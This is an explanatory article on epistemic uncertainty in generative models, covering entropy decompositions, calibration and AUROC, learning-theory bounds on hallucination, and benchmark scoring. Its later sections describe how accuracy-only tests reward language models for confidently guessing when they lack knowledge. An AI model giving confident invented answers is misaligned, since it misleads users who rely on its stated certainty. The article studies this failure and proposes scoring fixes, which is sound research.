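# Epistemic uncertainty in generative models and the case for designs that represent it

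## What it means for a generative model to be uncertain

A generative model is a statistical model that learns a probability distribution over data, such as text, images or molecules, and produces new items by sampling from it. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Any system that generalises from a finite set of examples covers some subjects well and others badly, and a generative model's output often looks just as polished where the coverage is bad. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, so more data or information could reduce it. "Knowledge" here means whatever training has fixed in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions) that determine its output, and does not imply consciousness or belief.

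### From probabilities to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities along the way:

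$$p(z \mid x) = p(z_1 \mid x)\; p(z_2 \mid x, z_1) \cdots p(z_n \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{n-1})$$

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a function from a prompt to a distribution over strings. This is the model's predictive distribution, and the user normally sees a single draw from it.

The probabilities come from training in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until a huge body of existing text has high probability under the model. This produces a base model. Further training, often with reinforcement learning (which rewards some outputs over others), turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

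Suppose someone asks a base model for an obscure person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability almost evenly over 365 dates. The distribution shows that the model doesn't know the answer. But sampling returns only one date, in a sentence as fluent as one about the date of Christmas, and the sentence doesn't show that the other 364 dates were about as likely.

The result is usually a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three popular chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

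Papers define hallucination differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) includes answers that contradict the prompt or a supplied document. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would reserve the word for confident errors and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis. The definition most relevant to uncertainty is close to the second. It covers plausible, confidently presented outputs that are false and that the model produced itself rather than copied from its training data.

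None of the three chatbots abstained (declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates but is useless, so a fair test has to measure both coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and the accuracy of those answers.

### Two reasons for the same 50%

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at 50%. A dictionary would answer the second question (it means head), but no study of past tosses will settle the next one.

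Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the matter itself, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic. Kang and colleagues write that aleatoric uncertainty appears in language where a phrase is ambiguous or several replies are equally valid. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained mainly on English and applied to a language with little available text. More text in that language would reduce the model's uncertainty.

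Hüllermeier and Waegeman further divide epistemic uncertainty by its source. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relationship, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Or the type may be adequate, but there may be too little data to identify the best model of that type.

An example from weather forecasting shows the difference between a probability and confidence in that probability. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, but unsure of her 20% estimate for another day because she has little data. Uncertainty about which predictive distribution is right is called second-order uncertainty.

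The difference matters in practice when someone can do something other than bet right away. Postponing a decision about a fair coin to collect more tosses is pointless, but looking up a Swahili word is useful. A chatbot with a search tool, or just permission to abstain, has such options on almost every factual question. If someone has to bet on heads or tails immediately, the difference may not matter, and Bayesian statisticians often argue that a decision requires only a single probability.

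### Splitting the total

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

A yes/no question at 50–50 has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90–10 it has about 0.47 bits, and at certainty it has none.

To represent second-order uncertainty one needs more than one candidate for the right model. In Bayesian statistics the candidates come from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after seeing the data. In practice they often come from an ensemble, several models trained differently for the same task. Write $w$ for a candidate, and $\bar p$ for the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by how credible each candidate is. Then

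$$\underbrace{H\big(\bar p(y \mid x)\big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H\big(p(y \mid x, w)\big)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the candidate models' individual predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this term is called aleatoric because this much uncertainty about the answer would remain even if we knew which candidate was right. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is how many bits knowing the right candidate would reduce our uncertainty about the answer by, on average. If all the candidates make the same prediction, knowing which one is right doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the term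 is zero.

If two equally credible candidates both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes/no question, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each candidate's entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one candidate instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each candidate's entropy is now only $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

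| Probability of "yes" under each candidate | Average prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who sees only the average prediction cannot tell these rows apart, and a conventional language model supplies only one output distribution. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that a learner that reports a single distribution as if it were exact has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction, so all of its entropy counts as aleatoric. The network may still be ignorant, but its output does not represent that ignorance separately.

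Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that using total entropy to choose which examples to collect next directs effort towards noisy cases from which the model has nothing left to learn.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to reveal the hidden difference. In its example, a network predicts whether a random person will call a certain drawing a rabbit or a duck, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. People may really split evenly over the drawing, or the network may have seen too few labels. Asking the network for a joint prediction about two people who look at the same drawing would show which is the case.

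If "yes" in the table stands for "rabbit", then with the candidates in the first row, a "rabbit" from the first person leaves the probability of a second "rabbit" at 0.5. In the second row, the first "rabbit" makes one candidate nine times as credible as the other, and the probability of a second rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. In the third row it rises to 1. So epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that changes with evidence. Osband and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, a network with very good single predictions leads to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas good joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal ones.

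The formula is exact, but its two terms depend on the candidates chosen. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and the input features. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, find that the popular definitions behind the split contradict each other. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that "reducible by more data" and "mutual information" do not describe the same thing.

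### What changes when the output is text

Researchers developed most of this theory for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and output one distribution per input. A language model produces a new distribution at every token, and the number of possible answers has no practical limit. So it isn't obvious what the $y$ in the formula should be.

If $y$ is the exact string, its entropy does not distinguish varied wording from ignorance of a fact. Asked for France's capital, a model might give four equally likely wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Asked when some minor treaty was signed, it might give four different years with equal probability, always in the same sentence. The entropy over strings is 2 bits in both cases, although the model is ignorant of the fact only in the second.

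Grouping the strings by meaning separates the two cases, because the entropy over meanings is 0 bits for Paris and 2 bits for the treaty. Nakkiran and colleagues formalise the grouping as a function that maps each string to an answer class, and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings. Since nobody can list all the strings, they sample answers and have a second language model reduce each to a short canonical form. Semantic entropy, a widely used signal for detecting hallucinations, is the entropy over such groups.

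Even after answers are grouped by meaning, some of the remaining spread doesn't come from ignorance. If a model is asked to name a French city, "Lyon", "Nice" and "Lille" differ in meaning and are all correct. People who ask for a story, a slogan or a recipe usually want variety. High entropy over meanings is evidence of ignorance only when the question has one right answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies open-ended generation as the setting where standard measures fail, because both confidence and correctness are harder to define there.

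The opposite failure is a false sentence with a high probability. This is partly an effect of length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, while three tokens at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.51, so a short false sentence can easily score higher than a longer true one. The training objective is a deeper cause. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) notes that hallucinated statements can receive high likelihood because training aims at fluent continuation. Once a model has drawn the wrong composer for a symphony, the words that follow may be easy to predict from that name, and their high probabilities carry no information about whether the name was right.

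The main concern is therefore a confident-looking answer that hides high epistemic uncertainty. According to *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), existing detectors tend to rely on signals that reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, or a mix of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Right on average, and right about which

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual score, expected calibration error, is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The confidence can come from token probabilities, the share of sampled answers that agree, or a number the model writes when asked.

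Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They grouped each model's sampled answers to a question by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably close to calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining tends to correct miscalibration. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, simply shifting some probability away from its top answers would improve its fit to the data, and training tends to find simple improvements. This explanation assumes that the model has a usable estimate of which answer it will reach before it starts to write. In the same tests, both step-by-step reasoning and instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration.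 *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six models with base and instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence does not help identify its wrong answers. Yona and colleagues describe one such model, which attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A second model might also be right on 60 questions out of 100, but give a confidence of 0.9 to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other fifty, of which 15 are right. It is just as well calibrated. If it abstains on the low-confidence half, its error rate among the answers it gives falls from 40% to 10%, although it also withholds 15 correct answers.

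The second model has discrimination, which the first lacks. The standard score for discrimination is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. One right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, and the bet is that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with ties counting half. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores about 0.81.

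An AUROC of 0.81 is near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues find for realistic factual questions, mostly 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more, well above what any method they found achieves on such questions. The exact losses depend on the simulation, but they make it understandable that developers release models that answer nearly everything.

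Training a model for calibration does not necessarily improve its discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its stated confidence and the correctness of its answer. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures discrimination, did not rise. Before training, nearly all the model's stated confidences were at a few high values, and training mostly changed how often it used each of them. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A preliminary round of training on a wider spread of confidence values improved both calibration error and AUROC, so the failure was at least partly due to the training method.

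Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the use. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its score, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* considers AUROC less useful for deployment for that reason. Calibration matters more to a doctor who reads "90%" beside a single suggestion and needs such suggestions to be right 90% of the time, while ranking matters more when a system must decide which of a thousand answers to withhold. Neither measure shows whether the uncertainty is epistemic, because a forecast of 50% for every coin toss and a guess of 50% for every Swahili word can be equally well calibrated.

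### The positions in dispute

Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Kalai and colleagues see hallucination mainly as a problem of incentives, because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for abstention, so they would change the scoring. Others hold that trained models already contain a usable signal of their own ignorance, and that the task is to extract it or have the model express it. Osband and colleagues are among those who build uncertainty in explicitly, through Bayesian methods, ensembles or small additional networks. Advocates of credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions all compatible with the evidence, think that even a distribution over models can be more precise than the data justify. Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits conversation, since a clarifying question can turn one into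 the other, and Young would replace it with a division into three. Researchers also disagree about whether explicit uncertainty, where it works, is worth the extra computation.

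## How gaps in training data become hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining, and its persistence to tests that reward guessing. To explain the origin, they use learning theory, the mathematics of how well an algorithm can generalise from examples. They prove that a base model fitted closely to its training text will produce falsehoods about certain kinds of fact, even if that text contains no false statements.

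### Generating is at least as hard as judging

A model that writes only valid answers must in effect be able to tell valid answers from invalid ones. The proof makes this precise with a test called Is-It-Valid. The test uses a finite set of plausible texts, made up of valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. Half of the test items come from the training distribution $p$, so they are all valid. The other half come from $\mathcal E$, with every error equally likely. The task is to label each item as valid or an error, and random guessing gets half of the labels wrong on average.

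Any language model can take this test without extra training. If $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, its label for a text $x$ is "valid" when $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$, and "error" otherwise. Theorem 1 connects the mistakes on the test with the mistakes in generated text:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.
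- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly.
- $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. Among all texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, it is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

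The proof counts the labelling mistakes separately above and below the threshold. The mistakes above it are erroneous texts that the model labels valid. Each one makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$. So these texts contribute at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model labels as errors. Suppose 30% of the training distribution's probability lies on such texts. They make up 15% of the test, because only half of the test comes from the training distribution. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that, since there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. Nearly all of the 30% therefore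 falls on errors, so the probability of generating an error below the threshold is again about twice the 15% share of the test that the model mislabels there.

This argument requires $\delta$ to be small, but it applies to any type of neural network, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the steepness of the training loss as all probabilities above the threshold are scaled by a common factor. Pretraining therefore tends to keep $\delta$ small, as it does with miscalibration in general. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability meets this condition.

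### Facts that follow no pattern

Theorem 1 implies that we can predict which errors to expect by asking which texts are hard to judge. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. Theorem 3 covers such facts. It assumes that each prompt has one right answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict another. It also assumes that the training text contains only right answers and abstentions, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that the model faces the same mix of prompts as in training.

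If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, we can treat the date as if it were chosen at random after training, because the text holds no information about it. Suppose the model labels 73 of the 365 dates valid. It then has an 80% chance of rejecting the right date, and it accepts 20% of the wrong dates on average. The test gives right and wrong dates equal weight, so the expected error is 50%, and it would be 50% however many dates the model accepted. Kalai and colleagues use this step in the proof of Theorem 3. Doubling the 50%, as Theorem 1 allows, means that almost every date the model gives for such people is wrong.

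The error rate is therefore at least about as large as the probability that the next birthday to come up is missing from the training text. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Alan Turing found a simple estimate for it, which is the fraction of observations that are of something seen exactly once. If a sample contains many of these one-offs, much of its source is probably still unseen. Suppose a text mentions Ann's birthday five times, Bo's three times, and Cy's and Di's once each. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, so the estimated chance that the next mention is of somebody new is 20%.

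Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. Its denominator is the number of training examples $N$, here ten, and not the number of people. With $m$ for the number of wrong answers to whichever prompt has the fewest, Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is

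$$0.20 - 0 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{6\ln 10^8 + 35}{\sqrt{10^8}} \;\approx\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \;\approx\; 0.18$$

So at least about 18% of the model's responses are false. Kalai and colleagues give a figure of 20% for this case, leaving out the small terms. Those terms matter when data are scarce. With only a million examples, the last term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 8%.

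The theorem also gives an upper bound by constructing a calibrated model. In the 100-million case, this model's error rate is at most about 20.1%, so no proof could guarantee an error rate much higher than 18%. The model memorises every birthday in the training text, including those that occur once, and guesses evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. Singletons therefore only indicate how many facts are missing from the training text altogether, and the theorem does not imply that models must get the singletons themselves wrong.

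For people missing from the training data, this model's distribution over dates has an entropy of about 8.5 bits, the highest possible value, so its epistemic uncertainty is still visible before sampling. The theorem is therefore compatible with a base model having a usable signal of that uncertainty.

### Errors that have other causes

When the singleton rate is zero, the bound sets no minimum rate of hallucination. Country capitals, for example, each appear many times in any large body of text, and models rarely get them wrong. Few titles of books and articles should occur only once either, because authors advertise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text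 would.

The other source of epistemic uncertainty from the previous section is a type of model that cannot represent the true relationship, however much data it has. Theorem 1 covers this case too. If even the best parameter settings leave a high error on the Is-It-Valid test, the generation error must be about twice that, less the same corrections. For example, the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike, because both end in the same two words. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options and the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

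Letter counting is a more recent example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps and presumably had similar training data, got the right answer by spelling the word letter by letter.

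The preprint lists further causes. Some questions are computationally intractable, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message. Others differ from anything in the training text. For example, a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier because the usual riddle is worded differently. Real training text also contains falsehoods, so error rates may well be higher than the bounds.

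### How a model can escape the bound

A model makes no errors if it answers every prompt with "I don't know" or only recites random documents from error-free training text. The preprint adds the more useful example of a system that answers what it can using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

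These systems escape the lower bound because their $\delta$ is large. For example, a model might memorise the birthdays in its training text and abstain for everybody else. In the example with 20% singletons, the training distribution gives about 20% of its probability to dates that this model never produces. The model gives that probability to "I don't know" instead, so $\delta$ is about 0.20 and the lower bound falls below zero. This makes the model worse at predicting text but more truthful about birthdays. Adding abstentions to the training text would not have the same effect, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as abstentions appear in the text, and Theorem 3 already accounts for that.

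In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that when a model generates text without a prompt, its hallucination rate is at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus miscalibration and some small terms. Their example of an arbitrary fact is what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. If half of such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

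That theorem requires stronger assumptions: each document contains at most one fact, falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. The setting does not include abstention. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from the result that hallucination is inevitable. They also see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination about facts that recur in the data, or about rule-governed matters such as arithmetic.

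Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumptions about rare truths and equally likely unseen statements but drop calibration, and consider only how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If at most a thousand of a million unseen statements are true, then on average at least 99.9% of that probability falls on false ones. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability to statements the model has seen, or to abstention. This result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, which rules out generalisation, such as when a model that has learned to add gives the right answer to a sum that is not in its training data.

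Das and Srivastava also trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous few, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the share that human and machine judges rejected. But the judges decided whether a sentence could be a review, which tests plausibility more than truth.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem more closely in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained models on lists of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) to predict each entry from the one before it, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

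They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In one run, they fine-tuned the language model T5-small on invented biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about level, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. With two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. These differences are compatible with a lower bound, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but the actual rate can be anywhere above it.

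The evidence supports the direction of the effect in small models with artificial data. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the published paper. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on a leading commercial model because, as Das and Srivastava note, its training data are rarely available.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a much broader conclusion using a different argument. It assumes that every prompt has exactly one correct output, which some computer program could produce, and counts a model as hallucinating if it ever deviates from that output. The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

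We can list all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all possible prompts as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Suppose we define the truth so that the correct output for each prompt $s_i$ differs from what $h_i$ produces. Every model is then wrong on at least one prompt. If we define the correct output for each $s_i$ to differ from the outputs of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. More data or a better architecture makes no difference, because the improved model is already on the list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is pervasive rather than exceptional.

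That conclusion goes too far. The proof constructs a truth to contradict the models, and gives no reason to think that people's questions have such answers. It also gives no error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which a single truth contradicts all computable models at once. But they point out that an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny probability. A model that fails on every prompt of more than a million words fails on infinitely many prompts, but people will very rarely type one.

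Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They argue that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. However, the amount of data needed may be far more than exists. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows, so one-off facts may persist in training data of any realistic size.

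Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that draw on external knowledge such as a database. Their more practical examples are problems that take too long to compute. The number of steps needed to list all strings of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet doubles with each additional character, so a model with a more limited running time cannot produce the full list once $n$ is large enough, though it could still decline the request.

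### Staying valid at the cost of variety

A model that only reproduces what it has seen is safe but limited. A third line of theory concerns how much of a language a generator can cover without producing anything invalid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan set up the problem in 2024 as "language generation in the limit". An adversary picks a target language, defined as an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one so that every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a string it has not yet been shown, and it is never told when an output is wrong. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target.

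Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, recount the result that an algorithm can succeed at generation for every countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This was surprising because older theorems had shown that identifying the target language is often impossible. Generation is easier because the algorithm can restrict itself to safe outputs. Suppose the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the examples so far are 12 and 30. Multiples of 6 are valid under every candidate that fits the examples. But if the target is the even numbers, an algorithm that kept to multiples of 6 would miss two thirds of them. Further examples soon identify the target in this simple collection, but in richer ones the algorithm may have to remain cautious permanently.

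Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can end up producing a vanishing share of the target. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether this loss of variety, known as mode collapse, is unavoidable. They define breadth strictly, as the ability to produce every string of the target that the generator has not seen. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must then either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the whole target.

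The conflict shrinks under a milder definition. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei eventually makes no errors and covers at least half of the target for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which in the worst case make up the other half.

Panigrahi and colleagues also examine what happens if an algorithm may go on making errors forever, as long as they stay below a fixed share of its outputs. For some uncountable collections, which are too large to list, no algorithm can succeed if it must eventually stop making errors, but one can succeed if its errors continue while becoming ever rarer. For another collection, error-free generation is possible but covers a vanishing share of the target in the worst case, and no amount of permitted hallucination improves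 that guarantee. These collections were constructed to prove theorems and are little guide to how often a chatbot will err, but they do show that allowing more hallucination does not always increase variety.

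## The case for changing what models are rewarded for

Missing facts explain why a base model guesses, but not why chatbots still do, since developers train base models further and could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do so because of the tests they use to select models. On this view, the remedy is to change what tests and training reward, without having to change the network.

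### Why guessing wins

Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, guessing 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing.

The proof extends to any question with a finite number of plausible responses, at least one of which the grader will accept. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to each response being right, at least one must be above zero, so that response has an expected score above zero. Abstaining scores zero, so it is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. The argument applies to any type of network.

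On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard tests) from four leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. These include SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 hard academic questions. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, and one that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4.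 "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time would get a perfect calibration score.

The audit describes leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. It shows how the tests score answers, but not how strongly developers respond to them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy is not all that developers care about. Still, Kalai and colleagues expect separate hallucination tests to have little effect as long as the best-known tests keep rewarding guesses, so they propose changing those tests.

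### Stating the price of an error

Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worth more than abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. It rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is 75%.

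The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty for errors in each question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for adjusting its caution to the test, and any fixed level of caution will be wrong for some penalties. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well across tests by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

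An open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers reversed the accuracy ranking of the two OpenAI models. When both were instructed to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test was due to abstaining, not to less knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues then asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple protection against hallucination. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. They tried this consistency check on four leading models of early 2026, with default settings:

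| Model | Plain accuracy, without → with check | Penalty 1, not stated, without check | Penalty 1, stated, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

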